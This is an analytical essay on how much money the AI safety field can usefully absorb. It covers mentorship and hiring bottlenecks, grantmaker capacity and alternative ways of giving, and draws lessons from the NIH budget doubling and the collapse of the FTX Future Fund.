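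### Do employers demand too much experience?

Employers may be turning away people who would have done well. MATS studied a related question, how well fellows' applications predicted the ratings their mentors later gave them. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that everything recorded about applicants together explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. (The summary says less than 25 percent, which is true of only one cohort.) Even these figures may be too high, because each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows. No single feature, including formal education, was a strong predictor in all three cohorts.

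The coding test did especially badly. In a broader analysis, MATS (2026) found that an admitted applicant outscored a rejected one about 70 to 78 percent of the time, but that among admitted fellows the score had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings. MATS recommended giving the test less weight or dropping it.

This is weaker evidence against high standards than it seems. MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, nearly all of whom were strong applicants. If it had also admitted people who could barely program, the coding test might have predicted ratings very well. The ratings also mostly reflect a mentor's overall impression of a few months of supervised work, not the independent work that employers want. Kidd said that fellows with earlier research experience do much better on average.

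MATS doesn't require formal credentials. The median fellow is 27, and about 20 percent of fellows have no bachelor's degree, while about 15 percent have a doctorate. But the bar is high. Rocket and colleagues explain that MATS would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one, because mentors' time is so limited. That policy makes sense, but it means some good people will be rejected, and poor predictors make such mistakes more common.

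Some juniors may also become useful sooner than employers expect. Kairos used to estimate that the best people in its programs needed one to three years to have an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. This applies only to roughly the top tenth of participants in its research program SPAR. Kairos attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, which leads people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. If Kairos is right, employers who reject these people are losing good researchers. But someone who contributes within nine months may still need years to become a good supervisor.

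Even an employer that judges applicants perfectly may train too few. In the earlier example, a beginner who adds 0.1 takes up 0.05 of a senior's year and costs the employer a salary. If the beginner becomes senior and then takes a job elsewhere, another employer gets the benefit. A funder that cares about the whole field should value that benefit too, and may need to pay employers to train people.

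Suppose a junior earns $150,000 and the funder values a lost year of a senior's time at $900,000, roughly the annual cost of adding a researcher through general raises when few people respond. Each junior then costs $195,000 a year in salary and senior time, or $585,000 over three years. If half become senior, each new senior costs $1.17 million to train and perhaps $350,000 a year to employ, compared with $900,000 a year for each researcher added through raises. Training becomes cheaper once a new senior has worked for a little over two years, although the funder must first wait through three years of training.

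### Making supervision go further

Research managers can take over the parts of supervision that don't require a leading researcher. *What I like about MATS and Research Management* describes an arrangement in which a mentor and fellow meet for 30 minutes a week by default and discuss only the research. The research manager helps with everything else, such as keeping the fellow accountable.

Rocket and colleagues asked participants what this help had achieved. The median fellow reported gaining ten productive hours over the program and the median mentor four, and both reported accomplishing about 10 percent more. Four hours is not enough for a mentor to take on another fellow, who would need at least ten hours of meetings at an hour a week. On this evidence, research managers helped fellows get more out of the mentoring they already had, but did little to increase the number of fellows each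 mentor could take. These self-reported figures date from early 2024, and a more developed service might do better.

Good research managers are also scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that they needn't be excellent researchers, which should make them easier to find than mentors. But 40 percent of mentors who had a research manager said the manager could have used more research experience. The more research experience mentors require of managers, the more managers have to come from the same small group of people as mentors. Kidd mentioned that Google separates managing research from managing people, so nobody has to be outstanding at both.

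Larger programs can use mentors whom more selective programs leave out. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expects to accept well over 500 people. Kairos has kept the cost of each additional participant low and now plans to hire research managers to support newer or less experienced mentors. If that works, more people could supervise, which matters more than giving every expert a fourth junior to supervise. Kairos has identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core safety organizations after any of its programs, a count it considers conservative. That is small compared with the number of people now going through SPAR, though many of them will have had little time to find a job.

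Better trials would help employers and mentors give their time to the right people. Some of the employers MATS interviewed thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which could assess four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research.

A program can use both. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentors at MATS, runs an online trial and then chooses some of its participants for the full fellowship. In winter 2023–24, 10 of 30 advanced. For summer 2026, DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a mailing-list notice, announced a five-week trial for about 32 people. Fellows who do well in the main MATS program can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded research, and MATS's *Autumn 2026* page says that roughly 80 percent of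 recent applicants were accepted. By the end, an employer can review up to 15 months of a candidate's work, and the candidate has had more time to learn to work without a supervisor.

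## The people who decide on grants

Philanthropic money can't pay a researcher or a mentor until someone has decided where to send it. At foundations, grantmakers do this work. They look for people to fund, examine their plans and recommend an amount. If a field has g grantmakers, and each can place m dollars well in a year, then

grantmaking capacity = g × m.

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) puts the number of grantmakers worldwide, g, at 30 to 60. Hazell had just left Coefficient Giving, where Luke Muehlhauser is a managing director. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Muehlhauser expected a new hire there to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If each grantmaker moved $30 million a year, total capacity would be $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion. Funders' plans for 2026 add up to roughly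 $1.8 billion (*AI safety funder bulletin*, 2026), so 60 grantmakers could place about all of it and 30 could place half. At $100 million each, even 30 could place more than the funders plan to give.

The headcount is a rough guess. Hazell spent 20 minutes on it, and got 70 to 90 after adding program leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs. The low end is probably an underestimate. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* says the 11 staff on one Coefficient Giving team are a third of the funder's AI grantmaking capacity, which implies about 33 people there alone.

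The value of m is even less certain. Those 11 people gave away just over $150 million in 2025, or about $14 million each. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators and expected to give more than $140 million that year, or about $47 million each, according to *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025). The amount per person depends heavily on the size of the grants, because checking a $2 million grant doesn't take 80 times as long as checking one for $25,000. By the bulletin's count, Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants in 2025, averaging $1.8 million, while Manifund, a platform for small grants, made 234 that averaged about $26,000.

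### Answering, renewing and creating

A grantmaker reads each application, questions the applicant and asks other people about them. The grantmaker may also suggest a different budget or make part of the money depend on results. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes a typical investigation as lasting one to three months and taking about 20 hours of the applicant's time. A renewal can go faster, because the funder already knows the organization and can look at what it did with the last grant.

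Creating an organization takes much longer. The grantmaker has to decide what the field lacks, work out what kind of organization would supply it, and persuade a suitable founder to leave another job. Then the founder needs help getting started. Some ideas turn out to be bad and some founders say no, so part of this work produces no grant. New organizations also tend to have small budgets.

Suppose renewing a $5 million grant takes two weeks, while creating an organization with a first budget of $2 million takes 12 weeks and succeeds half the time. In a 48-week year, a grantmaker could renew $120 million of grants or create two organizations with combined first budgets of $4 million. In this invented example, one person's m varies thirtyfold with the kind of work.

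Coefficient Giving has nevertheless moved staff toward creating organizations, because it saw important gaps that no good applicant had offered to fill. Muehlhauser's examples include a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialized outside auditors. To free up staff, Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals on AI governance.

Some grants fall between answering an application and creating an organization. Mendel describes how the researcher Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. After several conversations about doing something bigger, Gross and Rajashree Agrawal received $1 million and eventually founded Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct.

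### The argument of May 2026

Muehlhauser's post drew a long and often skeptical discussion. The post's main premise was that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, the money usually sits in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving's hiring rounds often end with posts unfilled, and when Mendel received an offer, no other candidate was left. If it is short of staff every year, the delay could be longer than Muehlhauser suggested, because next year's grantmakers will also have next year's money to place.

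Grantmakers can lose opportunities by deciding slowly. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI company. Coefficient Giving funded them to start an organization, but both had other offers and would probably have accepted them if the decision had taken longer.

Readers asked why Coefficient Giving didn't simply hire the next-best candidate. More than 1,500 people applied in that round, according to a rejection email that one applicant posted. Muehlhauser answered that people straight out of university often do well as generalist grantmakers, but that experienced managers can take on only so many of them. The same shortage of supervisors keeps research groups from hiring juniors. Fellowships may help a little. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* offers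 places to junior grantmakers who will help lead investigations. Mendel also feared that a much lower hiring bar would cause slow, widespread damage, but conceded that Coefficient Giving might have set the bar in the wrong place.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), disputed the premise. He said five organizations, Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell, could each use another $10 million. SFF recruits evaluators for a month or two, and they direct millions of dollars to groups like these on fairly simple grounds. Alexander argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that SFF should stop if it does harm.

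Muehlhauser wouldn't discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good one might still need money. It might want donors other than Coefficient Giving, or it might have good uses for more money that still fall short of the funder's standard. Hiring grantmakers would solve neither problem. But Muehlhauser also said that some groups were waiting for staff to consider a renewal, and others had found uses for more money soon after their last grant, when nobody had time to investigate again. Alexander has a point in those cases, since a quick top-up for a well-known grantee should need little work.

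The five organizations would absorb $50 million between them, about 5 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had not shown that hurried evaluators could place $10 million with one group. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists about $2.75 million in total for Palisade, METR, MATS and Tarbell. SFF's budget was one reason the total was not higher, and *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) includes recommendations that exceeded the money available.

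Marcus Abramovitch compared the number of grantmakers with the size of the field. With about 1,400 people in AI safety and 50 grantmakers, there are 28 safety workers per grantmaker. If an average organization has ten staff, that is about three organizations per grantmaker, and many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the better comparison was with everyone who could work in AI safety if somebody funded them. Abramovitch wasn't convinced. He thought that if good projects are scarcer than money, some grantmakers should perhaps run projects instead.

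Both sides' figures can be right only if the field changes a great deal. At $350,000 a year each, 28 people cost about $10 million a year. A new grantmaker who places $30 million a year has to support about 86 people at that rate, pay for far more computing, or make multi-year grants. The existing field can't keep many more grantmakers busy, so the case for hiring them depends on bringing in new people and starting new organizations.

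A reader named Buhl asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate grants less thoroughly instead of hiring. If a full investigation takes eight weeks and a short one takes three, a grantmaker can make six grants in 48 weeks with full investigations or 16 with short ones. If the grants are the same size, the short investigations do more good as long as the average grant made that way is worth at least 38 percent as much as one made after a full investigation. This assumes that there are 16 proposals worth considering and that a bad grant only wastes money, when it can also do harm. Another reader brought up Coefficient Giving's early grant to OpenAI, which looked terrible in hindsight. Hazell replied to Buhl that funders had already become less demanding than they were a year before.

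In July, Aaron Scher argued that when a funder has lots of money and few strong applicants, more grantmakers are useful only if they can create strong grantees. This seems to be the central issue, and Scher had seen no good evidence of how often grantmakers succeed at it. Funders can point to successes such as MATS, which Hazell cites. It began as a student side project and received its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was preparing for a cohort of five. But funders choose these examples, and nobody can work out a success rate without the failures. Hazell also says many of the best examples are too sensitive to publish. Buhl's experience with incubators suggested that a capable person usually does more good by founding one organization than by getting other people to found a couple.

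Open calls may also be more useful than the shift toward creating organizations suggests. Coefficient Giving reports that its first call for groups that help people into high-impact careers attracted so many good applications that it gave about $13 million to 28 organizations, far more than it had planned. That call wasn't specific to AI safety, but its result is a reason to be careful about closing others. Overall, there is a fairly strong case that a shortage of staff delays good grants, but a much weaker one that creating organizations is worth the staff time it takes.

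### Faster decisions at Coefficient Giving

Under Coefficient Giving's usual process, an investigator wrote up a proposed grant for a manager and senior leaders, who took another week or two to decide. In 2026 it shortened its investigations and cut steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above its standard. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving approved the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation.

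In 2024, the median wait between formal approval and payment was 22 days for an American nonprofit and 76 days for a university abroad. A fast decision therefore shortens the total wait by a smaller proportion for a foreign university than for an American nonprofit.

The growth in 2025 came mostly from hiring, and Mendel reported that the technical team's impact per dollar stayed about the same as the team tripled in size. In 2026 Coefficient Giving also raised the amount each grantmaker could place, which suggests that some of the earlier limit came from its own procedures. Larger grants also helped it place more money. Most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made for AI safety, biosecurity and similar risks date from 2026, and those to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch AI alone total about $300 million. It still names staff time as its main constraint.

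This evidence doesn't show whether the faster grants are as good as the earlier ones. Mendel's judgment came from the team that made the grants, and it predates the new procedures. A weak research project can look promising for two or three years, and the first grants under the new procedures are only months old. The higher volume shows that Coefficient Giving can commit money faster, but the organizations that receive it still have to hire people.

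### Other ways to give money away

In regranting, a funder divides its money among people who have other jobs and lets each make grants alone. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because they know of a few good opportunities that the professional has missed. This is plausible, particularly for small grants to people the big funders have never met. But Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, about $154,000 each. At that rate, about 195 regrantors would be needed to place the $30 million expected of one new hire at Coefficient Giving.

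Manifund's best evidence that its regrantors choose well is Timaeus, which got its initial funding from $143,000 of regrants in 2023 and later merged with Resolution. Manifund calculates that if the regrants had been an investment, they would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting in total. The calculation measures value by the $160 million grant Resolution received, but a large later grant mainly shows that another funder was impressed. Manifund also picked its successes after the fact, though they do show that regrantors sometimes back successful projects early.

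SFF's temporary evaluators place more money per hour than a full-time grantmaker. Each estimates how useful further money would be to each applicant, and software combines the estimates into grants. Twelve evaluators recommended $34.3 million in 2025. If each had spent only the 30 hours SFF asks for, they would have placed about $95,000 per hour, compared with roughly $17,000 for a full-time grantmaker who places $30 million in 1,800 hours.

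In practice, the evaluators work much longer than 30 hours. In the 2026 round they had to skim about 200 applications and form a view on at least 50. Thirty hours would allow 36 minutes for each of the 50 and no time for anything else. An evaluator from that round complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* of unreliable software, inexperienced colleagues and a five-month wait between the deadline and the decisions. SFF's organizers corrected several details and pointed out that they had approved more than $8 million of faster grants that April and May. Despite the complaints, the evaluator guessed that SFF's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who also took part, accepted the specific criticisms but had a more positive view overall, and would gladly have recommended far more money than the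 round had.

The evaluators' recommendations differ widely. In 2025 one group recommended $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another recommended $46,000, and the third recommended nothing. These figures overstate their disagreement, because the groups had different priorities and an applicant needs less from one group once another has funded it. Still, an applicant's result must depend a good deal on who evaluates that year.

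Lightcone Commons, a new platform, tries to fix some of these problems. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes plans for a first round of about $20 million and a new round every three months. Evaluators can stick to the subjects they know, and they earn 2 percent of the money they direct. That fee is cheap, at $400,000 on $20 million, but it rewards evaluators for directing more money whether or not the grants turn out well.

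In a block grant, a funder gives another grantmaker a large sum to divide up. Coefficient Giving has done this outside AI safety, as GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) describes. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, already had a research staff and had made $418 million in grants the year before. In AI safety, few grantmakers could handle close to that amount. Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, each have about one full-time person on AI safety grants. A block grant would save Coefficient Giving time, but these funds would have to hire more grantmakers before they could spend the money.

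Prizes let a funder judge work after it is done. The funder names a problem and pays whoever solves it, so it doesn't have to guess who will succeed. This works best when a solution is easy to check, as with a mathematical proof or a method that has to pass a fixed test. It works badly when the question is whether a research agenda was worth pursuing, and the judges may need as much expertise as grantmakers do. Prizes also favor people who can afford to work for months without pay, so they do little for a new organization that has to pay salaries from its first month.

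## Absorptive capacity: how much a whole field can usefully spend

A field's absorptive capacity is the most that can be spent on it per year with the last dollar still meeting the funder's standard of usefulness. It combines the limits on grantmaking, hiring and supervision in one figure. Even if a funder hired more grantmakers and shortened its investigations, its next $100 million might do little good because the organizations it supports can't hire or have nobody to supervise their recruits.

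In symbols, let v(S, T) be the good done by the last dollar when the field spends S a year and has had T years to prepare. If the funder wants every dollar to do at least b units of good, then

absorptive capacity = the largest S for which v(S, T) ≥ b.

How much money AI safety could absorb depends on how much good a funder requires the last dollar to do and how long the field has to grow. Suppose the last dollar does 10 units of good if the field spends $1 billion this year, but only 5 if it spends $2 billion. This year's capacity is then $1 billion for a funder that requires 10 units and $2 billion for one that accepts 5. With three years to train people and build organizations, the last dollar might do 10 units of good even at $2 billion. The five organizations that Scott Alexander says could each use another $10 million show spare capacity by his standard, which may be lower than Coefficient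 Giving's.

### Other uses of the term

In management research, "absorptive capacity" usually means what Cohen and Levinthal used it to mean in 1990: a firm's ability to recognize useful outside knowledge, take it in and profit from it. They argued that this ability depends on what the firm already knows. A safety lab could be excellent at learning from others' research and still be unable to take on another researcher.

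Charity evaluators such as GiveWell use "room for more funding" to mean the extra money a particular charity could use well. Adding up these amounts across existing charities gives a poor estimate of how much a whole field could use. The total can be too low, because it leaves out organizations that don't exist yet, or too high, because several charities may be planning to hire the same people.

Development economists use the term in a sense closer to the one used here. A government that is short of engineers and accountants can't build roads much faster because a donor will pay for them, so at some point more aid stops helping. McGillivray and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found estimates of that point ranging from about 15 to 45 percent of the receiving country's GDP. Those estimates drew on decades of data from many countries, while AI safety has only a few years of data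 from one small field.

### How the limits combine

Suppose that over the next year grantmakers can place $1 billion, organizations can expand enough to use $1.3 billion, and senior researchers can supervise enough people to use $1.6 billion, all at the same standard. If every dollar needs a grantmaker, an employer and a supervisor, then

capacity = min(1.0, 1.3, 1.6) = $1 billion.

Doubling the number of grantmakers would let them place $2 billion, but capacity would rise only to $1.3 billion, because organizations couldn't expand any faster. If the funder then paid for enough managers and offices to remove that limit, capacity would rise to $1.6 billion. Supervision would then become the constraint, so extra mentors would raise capacity, which they wouldn't have done at the start.

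People in the field may name different shortages because each sees the limit closest to their own work. Grantmakers say they lack staff time, and METR says it lacks candidates. Both can be right, since the tightest limit differs between organizations.

Assuming that the tightest limit alone sets capacity exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some spending avoids that limit. A bigger computing budget for an existing team doesn't require another supervisor, and an experienced recruit from another field needs less mentoring than a graduate. But the limits depend on the same people. A senior researcher who becomes a grantmaker or founds an organization eases one shortage but has less time to mentor, which worsens another.

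### The doubling of the NIH budget

American biomedical research shows what a large field does with a surge of money. Between 1998 and 2003, the US government doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the country's basic research in biology, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, estimate that the increase was 66 percent after adjusting for the rising cost of research, or about 11 percent a year. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments are growing much faster and are on course to increase about sixfold in two years.

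Scientists had no trouble finding uses for the money. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) reports that yearly grant applications rose from about 24,400 in the mid-1990s to 34,700 in 2003, and awards from about 7,100 to 10,400. Around 30 percent of applications succeeded both before the doubling and at its end. The average new R01, the standard grant that lets a scientist run a lab, also grew from $217,000 in 1997 to $345,000 in 2003.

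Scientists wrote more applications because more money was available, so the steady success rate is weak evidence that the field could have absorbed even more. The rate also doesn't measure whether the last grant funded was as good as before.

Labs grew mainly by adding postdocs, researchers with doctorates who work in temporary jobs under a senior scientist. The number of postdocs in the biological sciences rose by 18 percent, while the number of scientists running labs barely changed. Many of the additional postdocs came from abroad, and about half of the foreign-born ones had earned their doctorates outside the United States. Labs could therefore expand without waiting six years for new American graduates.

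Some of the growth came from people staying longer. Hur and colleagues compared biomedical postdocs with postdocs in other fields and found that the doubling kept the biomedical postdocs in their positions about six months longer. The number of papers per person didn't change significantly. Permanent residents from abroad published about 44 percent more, but US citizens stayed eight months longer without publishing more. Many were probably waiting for permanent jobs, so a count of postdocs would overstate how much the field's useful labor had grown.

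### When the growth stopped

After 2003 the NIH budget grew by 3 percent, then 2.2 percent, then not at all. By 2007 it bought about 11 percent less research than at its peak.

Even without that decline, newcomers would have struggled. Freeman and Van Reenen model the number of scientists as last year's number, minus those who leave, plus those who join. For example, a field of 1,000 scientists in which 5 percent leave each year needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To grow to 1,500 in five equal yearly steps, it needs 150 newcomers in the first year and 170 in the fifth. After that, it needs only 75 a year. People who trained during the boom then find fewer than half as many openings as there were in the fifth year, even though the budget hasn't been cut.

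AI safety is more exposed to this problem because it is growing faster. If the field grows by 26 percent a year and 10 percent of its people leave, it needs newcomers equal to 36 percent of its size each year, compared with 10 percent if it stopped growing.

Multi-year grants also make the money available for new grants swing more than the total budget. *Magnified Effects of Changes in NIH Research Funding Levels* (Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Gomez Diaz, 2012) explains this with a simple model in which every grant lasts four years and the yearly budget has long been $10 billion. Earlier grants take up $7.5 billion, which leaves $2.5 billion for new ones. If the budget rises by 20 percent to $12 billion, money for new grants rises by 80 percent to $4.5 billion. If the budget keeps rising by $2 billion a year until it reaches $20 billion and then stays there, money for new grants falls by 31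 percent in the first flat year.

The actual swings were milder, partly because the NIH's budget for research grants didn't quite double. Money for new grants rose by 31 percent in 1999 and fell by 5 percent in 2005. Smaller budget increases at the start and end would have reduced the swings. In the model, yearly budgets of $11 billion, $13.5 billion, $16 billion, $18.5 billion and $20 billion limit the first jump to 42 percent and avoid any later fall.

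A foundation can set aside the full cost of a grant when approving it, which protects the grant from cuts in the next year's budget. But grants made in a record year still come up for renewal around the same time. Redwood's two-year grant and Epoch AI's three-year grant, both from 2026, will run out around 2028 and 2029, regardless of what their funder can afford by then.

Between 2003 and 2006, applications for new NIH R01 grants rose from 18,738 to 22,150 while awards fell from 4,526 to 3,612, reducing the success rate from 24 to 16 percent. Scientists afraid of losing their labs submitted more proposals, which left them less time for research and for reviewing other people's work. The NIH also cut the number of lead scientists in its own laboratories by 9 percent.

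Competition for grants kept getting worse. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* reports that about 60,000 people applied in the five years ending in 2003 and nearly 90,000 in the five years ending in 2015, but only about 27,500 won a grant in each period. The doubling was only one cause. The budget also lost 22 percent of its purchasing power between 2003 and 2015, and *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US* points to money that the NIH moved from outside scientists to contracts and its own research centers.

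### Careers that began in the boom

Students had chosen biomedical research while it was booming. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) found that when biomedical scientists' pay rose by 1 percent relative to the alternatives, graduate enrollment rose by about 3.4 percent in the same year. Pay six years later, when those students would be finishing, had no detectable effect on enrollment. Each additional NIH-funded student place was also associated with about one more new student. The resulting wave of new PhDs reached the job market just as funding stalled, and starting pay fell relative to other careers. These estimates use only eight yearly observations, so the exact numbers are unreliable, though earlier studies of engineers found a similar response to pay.

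Jobs in industry reduced the harm to life scientists. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* followed winners of competitive fellowships from 1992–94 and found that more of them ended up in industry than in tenured or tenure-track research posts. Safety researchers who lost their funding could often move to AI companies. That might be good for their careers, but the field would lose them if they switched to making AI systems more capable.

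People also leave when funding is only interrupted. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) linked university payments to tax and earnings records. In labs that depended on a single R01 grant, an interruption of more than 30 days raised the chance that a staff member was no longer working in the United States by 3 percentage points, a 40 percent increase. A field that loses trained people this way can't get them back simply by restoring the money.

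The shortage of grants can also put off people who haven't yet committed to research. *NIH research funding and early career physician scientists* describes an award that gives doctors paid time to learn research under supervision. Applications fell by a third after the NIH budget stopped growing, and awards fell from 293 in 2002 to 177 in 2011.

### What the extra money bought

Freeman and Van Reenen had trouble finding clear evidence that the doubling increased scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from American labs kept growing steadily, without the acceleration one might expect from so much new money. But Freeman and Van Reenen couldn't observe what would have happened without the increase, and a count of papers doesn't measure improvements in quality. Some of the money may also have gone to higher pay.

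Lerchenmueller (2018) reports worse results in *Does more money lead to more innovation?*, a working paper that matched scientists who won their first R01 with similar scientists who hadn't yet won one, both before the doubling and toward its end. Winners from the later period published 14 percent fewer papers over the next five years and received 16 percent fewer citations. The decline was largest among the most capable scientists, who chose safer projects when money was easier to get. Some of the decline may be due to the funding squeeze after 2003, which overlapped with those five years and meant the later winners had to spend more time looking for further grants.

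The NIH clearly spent its new money, but it is much less clear that it spent the last few billion dollars well. Freeman and Van Reenen think a slower increase would probably have produced more science for the same money.

### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety has already been through a boom that ended much more abruptly. In February 2022, the people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, with AI safety among its priorities. The fund made decisions quickly, used outside regrantors, and had committed about $160 million by the autumn. FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably could not honor many of its grants. The bankruptcy estate later sought to recover money already paid to some grantees.

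In a 2026 online discussion, one commenter recalled that many people had left well-paid jobs to start safety organizations, and guessed that perhaps hundreds had made hard-to-reverse career decisions, though nobody seems to have counted them. Total funding fell back to roughly its earlier level, but more people were competing for it, so grants became harder to win.

An estimate of absorptive capacity should use a rate of spending that funders can sustain, or subtract the likely loss if funding stops, because the first year of a five-year project may be worth little if the other four years never happen. In the summer of 2022, people were applying for money and starting work, but that was not enough to show that the field could absorb the money.

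Reserves would reduce that cost. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter article by Freeman and Van Reenen in *Issues in Science and Technology*, suggests adding a little to each research grant for a fund that supports researchers when budgets level off. A safety nonprofit that spends $10 million a year could run for six months on a $5 million reserve, often long enough to find another funder or help staff find other jobs. But that money can't pay for research while it is held in reserve.

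### How much money may arrive

In spring 2026 Zach Stein-Perlman, who analyzes giving opportunities in AI safety, estimated that almost $100 billion might be available for AI safety philanthropy. Most of it would come from Anthropic shares. Nonprofits in the field were then using about $1 billion a year. Stein-Perlman also reported that another reasonable person put the total at about $40 billion, and that the two hadn't debated the difference.

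Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stakes in the company. Forbes estimated that each owned just over 1.8 percent, so the pledges come to about 10 percent of Anthropic. They were worth about $38 billion at the company's February valuation of $380 billion, and would be worth about $150 billion at its listing valuation of $1.5 trillion. The latter figure is probably somewhat lower in reality, because new shares reduce the founders' percentage. Some employees have also made pledges.

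The pledges aren't legally binding, and much of the money may go to other causes. Stein-Perlman expected that founders, staff and investors wouldn't be able to sell freely until about six months after the listing, around May 2027. They may then take years to sell and donate. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the founders can give away their shares without losing voting control of Anthropic, so they have one less reason to delay.

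If a tenth of the $150 billion went to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive $1.5 billion a year, or $7.5 billion a year if half did. Both figures would be lower if Anthropic's share price fell.

### How quickly the value of money falls

Stein-Perlman thought the field still had good uses for more money, but that they were several times less valuable than what the average dollar already funded. He thought doubling the rate of spending would probably cut the value of the last dollar by about another half. He gave two reasons for this decline. The next people and organizations to receive money tend to be less capable, so each dollar buys less effective research labor. That labor also achieves less, because the first 100 people in a field take on more important problems than the 100 who arrive when it already has 900.

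In Cotton-Barratt's model, each doubling of spending halves the value of the last dollar, so that value is inversely proportional to spending. With Cook's exponent of 0.3, each doubling cuts the value by 38 percent. The table applies both rules to a field that now spends $1 billion a year.

| Lowest value the funder accepts, relative to today's last dollar | Yearly capacity if each doubling halves the value | Yearly capacity with Cook's exponent |
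|---|---|---|
| One-half | $2 billion | $2.7 billion |
| One-quarter | $4 billion | $7.2 billion |
| One-tenth | $10 billion | $27 billion |

The two rules give fairly similar answers for a modest increase in spending, but at the lowest standard they differ by a factor of almost three. Both are educated guesses about a field that has never spent close to $10 billion in a year.

Spending $100 billion over eight years would mean $12.5 billion a year, ignoring investment gains. If each doubling of annual spending halves the value of the last dollar, that dollar would do 8 percent as much good as today's last dollar. Spending $40 billion over the same period would mean $5 billion a year, and the last dollar would do 20 percent as much good as today's.

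Stein-Perlman concluded that there was about 30 times as much money as safety organizations could use. That ratio depends heavily on what the money earns before it is spent. He estimated that $1 billion a year for eight years would cost only about $2 billion today, which requires investments to double every year. At a return of 10 percent, it would cost $5.9 billion. If $40 billion is available, the return is 10 percent and the field can use $2 billion a year for eight years, there is a little over three times as much money as the field can use.

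Even on those cautious assumptions, donors would have more money than existing organizations could spend at close to today's standard. Stein-Perlman knew of few promising proposals for spending very large sums, although he thought paying AI systems to do safety research might eventually absorb far more.

### Asking for larger plans

Estimates like these can be too low because nonprofits plan around the money they expect to get. If an organization believes it can raise $5 million, it may never work out what it would do with $20 million. Coefficient Giving has been asking strong grantees for bigger plans. Its new $68 million grant to Epoch AI is more than double what it gave Epoch over the previous four years, and will raise its yearly support from less than $8.5 million to about $23 million. Coefficient Giving is also preparing for a possible wave of new donors and hopes a larger field will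 be ready to use their money well.

Manifund (2025) attributes part of the problem to how funders give. Grants typically cover a project's costs regardless of how valuable the results are. They also arrive slowly and come with restrictions. Funders play "funder chicken", each holding back in the hope that another will pay. Manifund notes that nonprofits working on climate change spend about $10 billion a year, roughly ten times what Stein-Perlman estimated for AI safety nonprofits. A cause can evidently absorb that much, but climate groups have had decades to grow.

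The strongest evidence that capacity can grow quickly comes from Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, which by its own account kept its impact per dollar steady as it tripled in size. Its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. If each doubling had halved the value of the last dollar, that value would have fallen by about 70 percent. But the team's hiring had eased one of the limits on its spending, and Stein-Perlman doesn't specify how long the field would have to prepare for a doubling. He could be right about a sudden increase even if a field that first hires grantmakers and managers can double its spending with little loss.

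Larger plans also create larger obligations. Larson and colleagues describe how, during the NIH doubling, some universities spent their own money on new laboratories and admitted more graduate students because they expected grants to support them. Redwood has already had to shrink once, and it takes a similar risk by expanding on a two-year grant. If Coefficient Giving wants its grantees to make larger plans, it should tell them how much it would keep paying if the Anthropic money came late or went elsewhere.

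## Why the best time to hire differs from the best time to spend

Suppose everyone who does safety research earns $300,000 a year, and any number of suitable people would start tomorrow at that wage. A funder that spends $30 million next year then gets 100 researcher-years of work that year. If it saves the money instead, it gets no work until it spends it, so its choice of when to spend also determines when people work.

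If there is also a deadline, such as the arrival of AI so powerful that later safety research comes too late, a funder would often do best to wait under these assumptions. $1.74 billion pays for 5,800 researcher-years today, but about 7,700 after three years at a 10 percent return. If work on the last day is as useful as work on the first, the funder should save everything until the final month and then hire more than 90,000 people. Diminishing returns would be a reason to spread the work out, but the assumptions would still let the funder hire any number of people overnight.

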